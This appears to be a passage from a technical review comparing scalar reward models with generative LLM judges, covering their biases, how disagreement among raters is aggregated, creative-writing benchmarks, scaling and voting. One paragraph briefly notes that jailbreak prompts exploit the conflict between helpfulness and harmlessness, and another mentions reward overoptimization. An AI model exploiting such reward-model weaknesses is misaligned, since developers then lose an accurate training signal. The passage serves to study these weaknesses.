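| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 12.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 11.4 |
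| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar | 22.2 | 46.8 | 13.6 | 23.2 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 38.2 | 35.2 | 19.8 | 32.5 | 39.3 | 23.3 |

*Percentages of correct choices that became wrong. The average covers the nine biases tested on both families, weighted by the number of items.*

Biases towards length, formatting and flattery occur in both scalar reward models and generative judges, and they vary far more within each family than between the two. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model trained on a large, carefully filtered dataset, was about half as easily misled as Qwen3-8B acting as a judge without special training. Position bias, self-preference and leniency towards long lists of rules are specific to judges, except that a pairwise reward model could also have position bias. A judge that reads one response at a time avoids position bias. None of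 the biases measured here is known to be confined to scalar models.

Scalar models reacted more than judges to statements of identity. On average, gender statements reversed 26% of the scalar models' correct choices and 18% of the judges', while race statements reversed 32% and 24%. Some of this effect may not be prejudice, because any irrelevant opening sentence might lower a response's score.

The rates for the best models also include a lot of noise. The changes turned 288 of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's correct choices into wrong ones and 243 of its wrong choices into correct ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

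Zhou and colleagues trained both kinds of model from Qwen2.5-7B using the same preference data. The judge was misled 20.7% of the time and the scalar model 33.3%, though the judge's figure covers three additional biases. They then added rejected responses that contained subtle errors and displayed a misleading feature. The judge learned from these through reinforcement learning. The scalar model used a loss that compares the chosen response with all the rejected ones at once:

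loss = −ln [e^(c/τ) / (e^(c/τ) + sum of e^(r/τ) over the rejected responses)]

Here c is the score of the chosen response, each r is the score of a rejected one, and τ is a constant. With a single rejected response and τ equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. The rates fell to 10.8% for the judge and 12.2% for the scalar model, so the extra data nearly closed the gap between them. For the scalar model, most of the improvement came from the data rather than the new loss.

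These results probably overstate the improvement. After the training, the scalar model was right on 80.5% of the altered pairs and 75.5% of the originals, and the judge was right on 77.4% and 72.1%. A model that ignored the misleading features should do about equally well on both. In most of the altered pairs, the misleading feature is in the worse response, so a model that has learned to penalize the feature gains accuracy on this test. That model could also mark down a good answer for being long or well formatted.

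## Subjective tasks and disagreement among people

Critics say that scalar reward models handle subjective tasks badly. This criticism combines two problems. The first is judging quality that can't be verified, such as which of two competent stories is more moving. The second is representing disagreement among people. Even a reward model that judged writing as well as an excellent editor would assign only one score to a poem that half its readers love and the other half hate.

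### One score for people who disagree

Suppose that 70% of raters prefer response A and 30% prefer response B. By the same calculation as for the length bonus, a scalar model learns a score gap of

a − b = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

A scalar reward model learns the same gap between responses A and B whether 70% of raters consistently prefer A and the rest prefer B, or every rater is unsure and picks A 70% of the time. The labels look identical, even though A is the wrong response for three people in ten in the first case and a slightly better response for everybody in the second.

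Policy training can make the policy write the majority's preferred response almost every time. With a KL penalty of size β, full training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.85/β). If the policy starts equally likely to write either response, it writes A 70% of the time after training with β = 1. With β = 0.1, it writes A about 4,800 times for every B, so almost everyone gets A, including the people who prefer B.

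If 70% of users prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, a policy that has no information about who is asking pleases the most users by always writing A. That pleases 70% of them, while choosing at random, with A 70% of the time and B 30%, pleases only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. To serve the minority as well, the policy needs information about users that the labels don't include.

Generative judges have the same problem, and the usual way of training them can make it worse. Under the +1 and −1 rule, a judge that always names A gets an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on this pair, while a judge that names A 70% of the time gets only 0.16. Training therefore pushes the judge to name A every time, whereas the scalar model's score gap still reflects the size of the majority. Developers may also discard the minority's labels before training if they keep only the most common label for each pair.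 *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that such majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out in general what a scalar reward model learns when its raters disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following.

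In one hypothetical example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

A comparison records which response a person prefers, but not how much is at stake for them, so content with a lower average benefit can score higher. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from other content, and 20% gain 10 units from reading about the grant. Information about the grant is worth more on average (2 units versus 0.8), but the other content wins 80% of comparisons, so its score is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

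The formal result concerns a model with unlimited data that compares randomly chosen pairs and can give each response any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that its scores put the responses in the order of their Borda count, which is named after a voting rule:

Borda count of A = average over all responses X of P(A over X)

The reason is short. Where the loss is lowest, its slope with respect to each score is zero, which gives

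sum over X of 1 / (1 + e^(x − a)) = sum over X of P(A over X)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A, and the right side is the number A actually gets. The left side increases with a, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

Under this rule, the ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses the developer sampled. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If the data contain only A and B, A gets the higher score. If they also contain C, A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. B now scores highest, although the raters' preferences haven't changed.

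Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the result also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely report that C is better than B, B's average falls to 40% and A comes first again.

### Predicting a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, a proposed way to account for hidden context, gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. In a simple version, the model outputs a mean and a variance for each response, and the probability that A beats B is the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context may matter.

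They tested the idea on preference data from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in one part of the data and the less harmful one in the other. The model detected where the two goals conflicted, even though its training data didn't show which part each pair came from. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, exploit this conflict. Scoring responses by a pessimistic estimate instead of the mean made the reward model much less likely to prefer the responses that jailbreaks produce. This approach makes sense for dangerous requests, but if used to judge poems, it would favor whatever nobody dislikes.

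Later work supports the idea that these distributions can reflect real disagreement. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, the predicted distributions more often had several peaks on examples where repeated human ratings were further apart.

Comparisons alone don't determine the score distributions. If the scores follow bell curves, the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the gap between their means divided by the combined standard deviation. A 70% win rate therefore fits a gap of 0.52 with a combined standard deviation of 1 as well as it fits a gap of 5.2 with one of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) resolves this ambiguity with extra labels that mark single responses as good, normal or bad.

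A distribution shows that people disagree, but not who holds which view. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) makes the reward depend on the user as well as the response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes such methods that need only a few preferences from a user, and others that train a separate reward model for each segment of the population.

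All of these methods need data that link choices to people, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this information is often missing. Without it, pairwise comparisons can completely hide a split among raters. If half of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair divides 50 to 50, just as it would if everyone chose at random. Asking each person to rank all three would reveal the two camps. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for three-way preferences instead of two-way ones.

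### WritingPreferenceBench

Recognizing quality is a separate problem, and it can be tested on pairs of responses where people mostly agree on which is better. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench for this purpose. The benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses to writing prompts, from poems and fantasy stories to slogans and eulogies.

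Twenty language models wrote five responses to each prompt. An automatic screen removed about 15% of them because they had serious grammatical errors, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better, the scores were at least one point apart, and the lengths weren't very different.

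The responses in each pair must have been only loosely matched for length. In English, the standard deviation of length was 1,802 for the preferred responses and 593 for the others, which couldn't happen if paired responses were nearly the same length.

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
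| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8* | 51.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Scalar | 46.8* | 53.5 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Judge trained to reason | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Judge trained to reason | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Judge trained to reason | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Prompted judge | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | Prompted judge | 48.1 | 42.0 |

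*Percentages of pairs in which the model chose the response the annotators preferred. The table shows three of the 14 prompted judges. One of the starred figures may be wrong, for the reason given below.*

The scalar models averaged 52.7% and the prompted judges 53.9%, both close to chance. Ying and colleagues report 81.8% for generative reward models, but that figure comes from one model in one language. The three trained judges averaged 64.6% across both languages.

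The comparison is also unfair to scalar models, partly because it includes AceMath, which was built to score mathematics. AceMath's English results match those of the Gemma-based Skywork model in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth, which suggests a copying error. Without AceMath and the other doubtful result, the scalar average rises to 54.9%. The claim that scalar models are statistically indistinguishable from chance is also false for at least one model, which scored 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, almost nine standard errors above 50%.

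Ying and colleagues emphasize how widely each model's accuracy varies by genre. For example, AceMath scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But nearly every score for Chinese poetry is a multiple of one-eleventh, so there were probably only 11 Chinese poetry pairs, and a difference that large could easily be due to chance.

The trained judges do better as a group, but written reasoning can't fully explain why. Two of them have 7 billion parameters and reason before giving a verdict, yet their average scores differ by 24 points. Only the stronger one was distilled from larger models, which may have taught it which qualities to look for, though nobody has tested this.

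Newer prompted judges still often disagree with human preferences about writing. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on a sample of 526 items from WritingPreferenceBench. With a plain prompt, accuracy ranged from 51.1% for GPT-4o-mini to 63.9% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on, and GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%. When the order of the responses was swapped, GPT-5.2 picked the same position in 46.0% of pairs. Kimi-K2.6 did so in only 10.6%, but its accuracy was still just 55.9%, so its judgments seem to be consistent but different from the annotators'.

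### LitBench

Scalar models do much better on a second benchmark, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025). It pairs stories written for the same prompt on a Reddit forum and uses readers' upvotes as labels. The winner needed a clear lead in votes and had to be the later post, so that it hadn't had more time to collect them. Because 65% of winners were longer than the losers, the researchers also removed pairs until length no longer predicted the result. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 older ones for training.

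The best scalar model trained on these pairs and the best generative judge that named a winner without writing out its reasoning both agreed with readers 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge, reached 73%. Judges trained to write out their reasoning before naming a winner reached 72%.

To test whether the scalar model's scores matched people's preferences on new stories, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories each for 40 prompts. The model scored the stories, and 46 people compared the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for each prompt. They chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41%. The preference was real but weak, considering that the two stories were the extremes of a large set.

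The two benchmarks reach different results mainly because the models had different training data. In LitBench, both the scalar models and the trained judges were trained on tens of thousands of examples of the taste they had to predict. None of the models in WritingPreferenceBench were, and its scalar models had been trained mainly on other things. LitBench is therefore better evidence about the scalar design, and it shows no disadvantage. WritingPreferenceBench better shows what happens when a developer uses an existing reward model on creative writing without training it for that purpose.

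The difference in how much reasoning helped may also come from training. LitBench's reasoning judges learned to imitate explanations from GPT-4.1, which was right on only 70% of pairs, and they may have learned its preferences as well as its reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewarded the RM-R1 judges for correct verdicts, whatever reasoning they used to reach them.

The benchmarks also measure different tastes. In one, a few trained annotators apply written standards to text by language models. LitBench instead uses Reddit users' votes on stories written by people, and Fein and colleagues noticed that the winning stories often had a twist or a good joke. They also warn that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. A model that predicts their votes has learned the majority taste of that group, so high accuracy on LitBench doesn't show that it can represent anyone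 else's taste.

### Many criteria or one in depth

Whether reasoning helps or hurts on subjective tasks may depend on the kind of reasoning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds in *Beyond Length Scaling*. A judge that reasons in breadth compares the responses on many criteria, such as tone, clarity and originality. A judge that reasons in depth works out its own answer to the prompt, then checks the responses against it on a few criteria.

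The judge Mix-GRM learned breadth from examples about preferences and depth from examples about correctness. Both kinds of examples came from ordinary judgments broken into small units, each with a criterion, an assessment and a verdict. The breadth examples combined units from several judgments, without duplicates. The depth examples kept up to about three units, with the assessments rewritten in light of a worked solution. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge for reaching the right verdict.

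| Reasoning style | Preference, after imitation | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after imitation | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Breadth only | 69.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| Depth only | 65.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| Both (Mix-GRM) | 70.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 78.7 |

*Average accuracy over the relevant parts of five benchmarks, in percent.*

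On preference tasks, breadth helped and depth hurt after imitation alone, but both scored 71.0% after reinforcement learning. The judge that could use both did best. During reinforcement learning, it also got better at choosing between them, and the share of its judgments in the expected style rose from 73% to 95%.

The preference tasks here cover chat, helpfulness, staying on topic and following instructions, and are only partly subjective. In one published example, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, and one of the responses is in English. The breadth judge identified the wrong language, while the depth judge focused on the history. Catching the error was useful, but a simple program could have done it. The results provide little evidence about whether breadth helps a judge recognize a good poem.

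*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rewards a judge for solving the prompt itself as well as for its verdict. For mathematics, a program checks the judge's solution. For creative writing, where nobody can check the judge's answer, *S2J* uses a scalar reward model and rewards the judge if its answer scores closer to the better response than to the worse one. Part of what the judge learns about subjective quality therefore comes from a scalar model.

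### Written rubrics

A rubric puts the standards in writing, where people can inspect and change them. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge is an ordinary language model with no special training. It works from a general guide that explains how to choose criteria, which ones matter most and which failures are unacceptable. For each pair of responses, the judge lists the important differences, writes criteria with weights to suit them, and compares the responses on one criterion at a time. Each comparison gets a score v from −2 to 2, where a positive number favors the first response. A program outside the model then combines them:

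overall score = sum of (weight × v) / sum of weights

Suppose one wedding toast is warmer (v = 1) and closer to the requested length (v = 1) than a second, which is far more original (v = −2). With weights of 5 for warmth, 2 for length and 3 for originality, the score is (5 + 2 − 6) / 10 = 0.1, and the first toast narrowly wins. If we swap the weights for warmth and originality, the score is (3 + 2 − 10) / 10 = −0.5, and the second toast wins. Anyone can see why the result changed, which is impossible with a single learned score. During policy training, the system adds a bonus or penalty for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.

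The guide comes from human preferences. A language model proposes additions, deletions and changes, and a search keeps the versions that agree most often with about 2,000 labeled comparisons. Experts then adapt the guide to particular fields. On the Chinese part of PPE Preference, where the labels are people's votes, the refined guide scored 82.3% and the original 74.6%. Criteria written from the prompt alone scored 75.5%.

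These results came from a judge with 235 billion parameters, while the best scalar model in the comparison scored 79.6% with 8 billion. When both kinds used the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the rubric judge scored much higher on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where most answers are right or wrong, but the scalar model agreed with people's votes more often, 76.4% to 73.5%. The scalar model had trained on 26 million preference pairs, so a rubric seems to be a weak substitute for large amounts of data about what people like. Jia and colleagues flagged some votes as errors after consulting strong language models and human reviewers, which may have helped the judges.

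In the tests by Chen and colleagues, rubrics helped most where the standards were easy to state. They raised average accuracy on one set of research reports from 54.8% to 70.8%. On creative writing, they raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 4.6 points and changed every other judge's accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Some of what readers value in a story may be hard to put into words.

Rubrics make disagreement easier to see, but they don't resolve it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their design "does not eliminate subjectivity". If 70% of couples want a warm toast and 30% want an original one, a single set of weights ranks the warm toast higher for everyone, as the single score did. A developer can keep two sets of weights and switch between them without retraining the judge, which is a practical advantage over a scalar model. But the developer still has to find out which toast each couple wants.

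## Scaling with data, model size and repeated sampling

The criticism that scalar reward models don't scale can refer to preference data, model size or computation during scoring. Published results show that these models gain substantially from a larger network, and give little support to the claim that they need far more preference data than judges do. Running a single scalar model again can't improve its score, but the best voting results for DeepSeek's judge also depend on a scalar model.

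### Preference data

In the PaTaRM paper, Jian and colleagues call scalar models "highly data-hungry". Their 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored about six points lower on RewardBench than a Skywork scalar model of the same size that was built on an older network. They attribute the difference to data, because they trained their model on only a curated subset.

The study didn't train one model on different amounts of data, so the result could have other explanations. For example, RewardBench questions may have leaked into the Skywork training data. When the study's scalar model and judge were trained on the same data, the scalar model also beat the judge on RewardBench, though not on RM-Bench.

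Judges vary widely in how much training data they use. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge, Mix-GRM, with other models on five benchmarks. Mix-GRM, trained on 30,000 examples, averaged 79.4%, while FARE-8B, a judge trained on 2.5 million, averaged 75.9%. The older Skywork scalar model averaged 76.5%. Large datasets can still help judges. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on up to a million labeled pairs and 1.5 million unlabeled ones, for which models supplied the labels and reasons. Its accuracy on RM-Bench generally rose with the amount of data, most steeply over the first 1.5 million examples.

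#### Skywork-Reward-V2

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, kept 26 million, and trained eight scalar models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using only the Bradley–Terry loss. The PaTaRM paper lacks this experiment.

Most of the work went into choosing the pairs. In the first stage, people checked a small set of labels, using search engines and other tools where needed. The researchers then trained a scalar model on the labels collected so far and tested it on the human-checked pairs. For each of these pairs, they retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs. They retrieved the most when the model chose wrongly, and when it chose correctly, they retrieved fewer the more confident it was. Language models labeled the new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million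 pairs. In the second stage, the researchers used scalar models and language-model judges to select which of the remaining pairs to keep, without further human input.

Adding curated preference pairs kept raising accuracy, but adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs from an early version of the dataset beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The finished Llama-based model averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 69.1% for its predecessor of the same size.

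Label quality evidently mattered more than the number of pairs. In a test of a single round, filtering by language models alone raised average accuracy by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Human labels added 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 3.2 when they also had written guidelines for each pair and access to outside tools.

The newer models were also more reliable at choosing from a large pool of responses. In the *GRAM-R²* tests, the older Skywork model picked worse programs as the number of candidates grew. The newer models' choices kept improving with more candidates on all five tasks in PPE Correctness, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model's on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

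These results show that scalar models can make good use of millions of pairs, and that a few hundred thousand good pairs are enough for them to perform well. Language models acting as judges helped to label and filter the data, so the results don't show that scalar models can do without judges.

#### WorldPM

Careful labeling is expensive, so another approach is to use preferences people have already expressed. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used visitors' votes to label 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They trained scalar models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets as the training data grew.

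On adversarial tests, where the worse response reads well but contains a planted error or misses the question, the loss fell steadily for models of every size. On the six objective tests, where the answers can be checked, the smallest model did not improve on any. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two but got worse on harder ones, and the largest model improved on all six.

On subjective tests, more data did not lower the loss for any of the models, whether the labels came from chat users, trained annotators or GPT-4. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter models also did about equally well.

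Style is part of the explanation. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of the validation pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had won. Its accuracy on the second group then rose while accuracy on the first held steady, so it was relying less on length. Relying less on length puts a model at a disadvantage on test sets whose raters favor long answers. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model did beat the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three subjective sets. More training data still didn't help, and they leave the reason open.

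Rising confidence can also increase the loss without changing which response a model prefers. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A. A model that gives A a 70% chance of winning has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives A a 95% chance has a loss of 0.93. Rising confidence can't be the whole explanation, because the adjustment for style also rescaled the models' scores.

The flat results on subjective tests may be due more to StackExchange votes than to scalar models. The Llama-based Skywork model, trained on curated pairs, scored 77.3% on PPE Preference, where the labels are chat users' votes, compared with 62.2% for its predecessor.

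#### POLAR

Most of POLAR's training needs no preference labels at all. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, first train a scalar model to recognize whether two responses came from the same language model. For each prompt, they take two responses, a₁ and a₂, from one language model and a third, b, from another. With s(x, y) for the score of response y when x is the reference, they minimize

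loss = ln(1 + e^(s(a₁, b) − s(a₁, a₂)))

The first stage uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but the response that should score higher is the one from the same model as the reference, rather than the one a rater preferred. Developers can generate as many of these examples as their budget allows. A second stage uses human rankings of three responses to teach the reward model which differences matter. The best response serves as the reference, and the reward model must score the second-best above the worst.

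The finished model still outputs one number, but that number measures how closely a new response resembles a reference response, so the model needs a good reference for every prompt.

Dou and colleagues trained five versions with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the loss on held-out examples closely followed

loss = 0.9 × N^−0.0425

where N is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters therefore lower the loss by about 9%. A similar formula related the loss to the amount of computation used in training.

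Both formulas describe how well POLAR distinguishes between language models, which is a different task from predicting human preferences. On preference tests, the versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters did about equally well, and versions that skipped the first stage of training were competitive with them. POLAR's lead over ordinary scalar models on those tests, such as 81.0% to 54.8% on science and engineering questions, may therefore come more from learning to use a reference than from the first stage. The first stage made a clearer difference when POLAR supplied rewards for training a policy. A policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 63.2% over 20 benchmarks, compared with 60.8% when the reward model had skipped that stage.

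### Model size

Larger scalar models are more accurate when trained on the same data. Skywork's Qwen3-based models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged 70.9%, 75.2%, 77.8% and 79.3% over seven benchmarks. The base model also matters, since the Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters scored 6.5 points higher than the Qwen3-based model of the same size.

The *WorldPM* experiments extend the comparison to 72 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained scalar reward models on a public set of about 800,000 pairs, starting some from ordinary language models and others from models that had already gone through WorldPM training.

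| Test | 7B | 7B after WorldPM | 72B | 72B after WorldPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference (people's votes) | 66.2 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 68.9 |
| PPE Correctness, broad knowledge | 68.0 | 70.3 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| PPE Correctness, graduate science | 57.3 | 57.6 | 62.5 | 63.8 |
| PPE Correctness, mathematics | 79.0 | 80.2 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 76.6 | 80.4 | 87.8 | 86.2 |
| RMB, harmlessness | 62.9 | 63.8 | 60.5 | 60.0 |

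*Accuracy in percent, adjusted for length and formatting.*

Increasing model size tenfold added about 11 points on broad knowledge and on RM-Bench's mathematics, but only 2 points on predicting people's votes, and it lowered accuracy on harmlessness. A larger network stores more facts and makes fewer calculation errors, which helps most when one response is wrong, but the added size can't make up for missing safety data.

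Generative judges also improve with size. In results collected by Liu and colleagues at Skywork, the J1 judge with 70 billion parameters scored 72.9% on PPE Correctness and 66.3% on PPE Preference, compared with 59.2% and 60.3% for the version with 8 billion. J1 and the *WorldPM* models had different training data, so we can't tell from these figures which design gains more from size.

DeepSeek-GRM covers a wider range, from 16 to 671 billion parameters, but Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek compared the sizes only on RewardBench. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 86.0% with a single judgment. The largest version scored about as well as the smaller one did with 32 votes (88.5%), so roughly 25 times as many parameters added only 2 or 3 points. The versions differed in more than size, however, because the 27-billion-parameter judge started from Google's Gemma, while the others started from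 DeepSeek models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Strong models also have little room to improve on RewardBench.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a harder test, shows larger differences between models. It had 22 models rank several responses to the same prompt by how well they followed its instructions. When ordinary chat models checked each instruction separately, Kendall's τ was 0.089 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.238 for one with 70 billion. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.609 and people reached 0.755.

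Specialized reward models did poorly when they had to rank whole responses. Skywork-Reward-V2, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 26 million preference pairs, scored highest among them at 0.133. RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to judge responses, scored 0.052. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.513 without special reward training. On this task, neither kind of specialized training made up for a weaker underlying model.

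### Adding up several judgments

A scalar model computes its score by fixed arithmetic, so it returns the same number every time for the same input, while a judge's scores vary because it samples each token from the probabilities its network computes.

DeepSeek's judge uses this variation by judging the same responses several times and adding up the scores. Suppose it judges responses A and B four times:

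| Judgment | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 7 | 6 |
| Third | 9 | 6 |
| Fourth | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 31 | 28 |

One judgment is a tie and another favors B, but A has the higher total. Adding scores also gives a finer scale, since one judgment can give a response only ten different scores and the total of four can be any whole number from 4 to 40. The total also reflects how strongly each judgment favored a response, which counting votes for A and B would not. Each judgment presents the responses in a new random order, so a preference for the first position tends to cancel out.

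Liu and colleagues report these averages over RewardBench, both halves of PPE, and RMB:

| Model | 1 judgment | 8 judgments | 32 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Judge | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| CLoud | 68.5 | 68.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM, first training stage only | 67.8 | 69.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with filtering | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

*Accuracy in percent, with randomly sampled text.*

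CLoud gained only 0.3 points from eight judgments because its scores hardly varied from one critique to the next. DeepSeek-GRM gained 1.5 points before reinforcement learning, its second stage of training, and 2.7 points after it, so reinforcement learning made its repeated judgments more useful.

Part of these gains recovers accuracy lost to random sampling, because they are measured against a single randomly sampled judgment. When the judge always writes the most probable next token, one judgment scores 69.9%, and voting over 32 sampled judgments scores only 1.1 points higher.

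Sampling more votes improved J1 much less than using a larger model did. On PPE Correctness, 32 votes raised the small version's score from 59.2% to 61.9%, while the large version scored 72.9% with a single judgment. DeepSeek's finding that voting can match a much larger model may therefore hold for RewardBench but not for harder questions of correctness.

### Filtering judgments with a scalar model

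Adding scores gives a careless judgment as much weight as a careful one. If the judge in the example had misread response A in its fourth judgment and scored A 3 and B 9, the totals would be 27 and 29, and B would win.

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek deal with this by training a second model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a judgment is correct. It reads the judge's principles and critique and outputs a number m, the estimated probability that the judgment picked the right response. Its training examples are judgments of responses with known labels, and the loss is

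−ln m if the judgment was correct, and −ln(1 − m) if it was wrong

The filter is trained on judgments from both the judge's own fine-tuning data and the finished judge, so its training examples include the kinds of mistakes it will have to catch. In use, it scores every judgment and discards the worse half before the remaining judgments are added up.

Suppose it gives the four judgments values of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2. It keeps the second and third, the totals become 16 and 12, and A wins again.

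With 32 judgments, filtering raised the average from 71.0% to 72.8%. It improved all four benchmarks, with the largest gain on PPE Correctness, from 60.4% to 63.2%. The number of judgments kept made little difference within a wide range. Keeping 8 of the 32 gave 72.7%, and keeping only the highest-rated one gave 71.5%, which was still better than adding up all 32.

The meta reward model is a scalar model built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma network. It adds 1.8 points to the result of plain voting, a larger gain than 32 votes give over the judge's best single judgment. DeepSeek's strongest result therefore combines a generative judge with a scalar model, so it is weak evidence that scalar models are the wrong tool for inference-time scaling. It also suggests that a scalar model can recognize a bad judgment that the judge produced.

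### Ensembles of scalar models

Running a scalar model again on the same response gives the same score, but a developer can train several models and average their scores. Models with different training data, base networks or random starting points make different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them out. In 2024 Coste and colleagues reported that such ensembles help limit overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving.

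A model whose scores are more spread out than the others' will dominate the average. Rescaling each model's scores to a similar spread prevents this.

An ensemble's benefit depends on how often its members are wrong about the same pairs. If three models are each right on 70% of pairs and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right on 78.4%. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right on only 70%. Public scalar models probably share many mistakes. In 2025, Liu and colleagues at Skywork found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

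Panels of different judges have the same problem. Statisticians estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

where n is the number of judges and γ is the average correlation between them. However large the panel grows, the result never exceeds 1/γ. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.49 among 13 judges on two datasets with human labels, which caps a panel at about two effective votes. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, the correlation was 0.71 and the cap about 1.4. Judges also agree because some responses really are better, so these caps may be too low. Even so, the measured gains leveled off at about three judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best judge on its own did better than the whole panel, because the majority vote diluted its verdicts with weaker ones.

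### Where more votes and longer reasoning stop helping

Repeated judgments by one model share even more of their mistakes. Majority voting makes a judge more likely to return its most common verdict, which helps only if that verdict is right. If a judge is right 70% of the time on a particular question, taking the majority of nine votes raises its accuracy to 90%, but if it is right 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to 27%.

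*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes this effect in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, when it checked the work of coding agents against written criteria. On about a fifth of the criteria, the model was wrong more often than right. Its accuracy on these fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero is true by definition, because the paper used the same nine runs to select this group. Accuracy over all the criteria is more informative, and it rose at first and then fell as votes were added.

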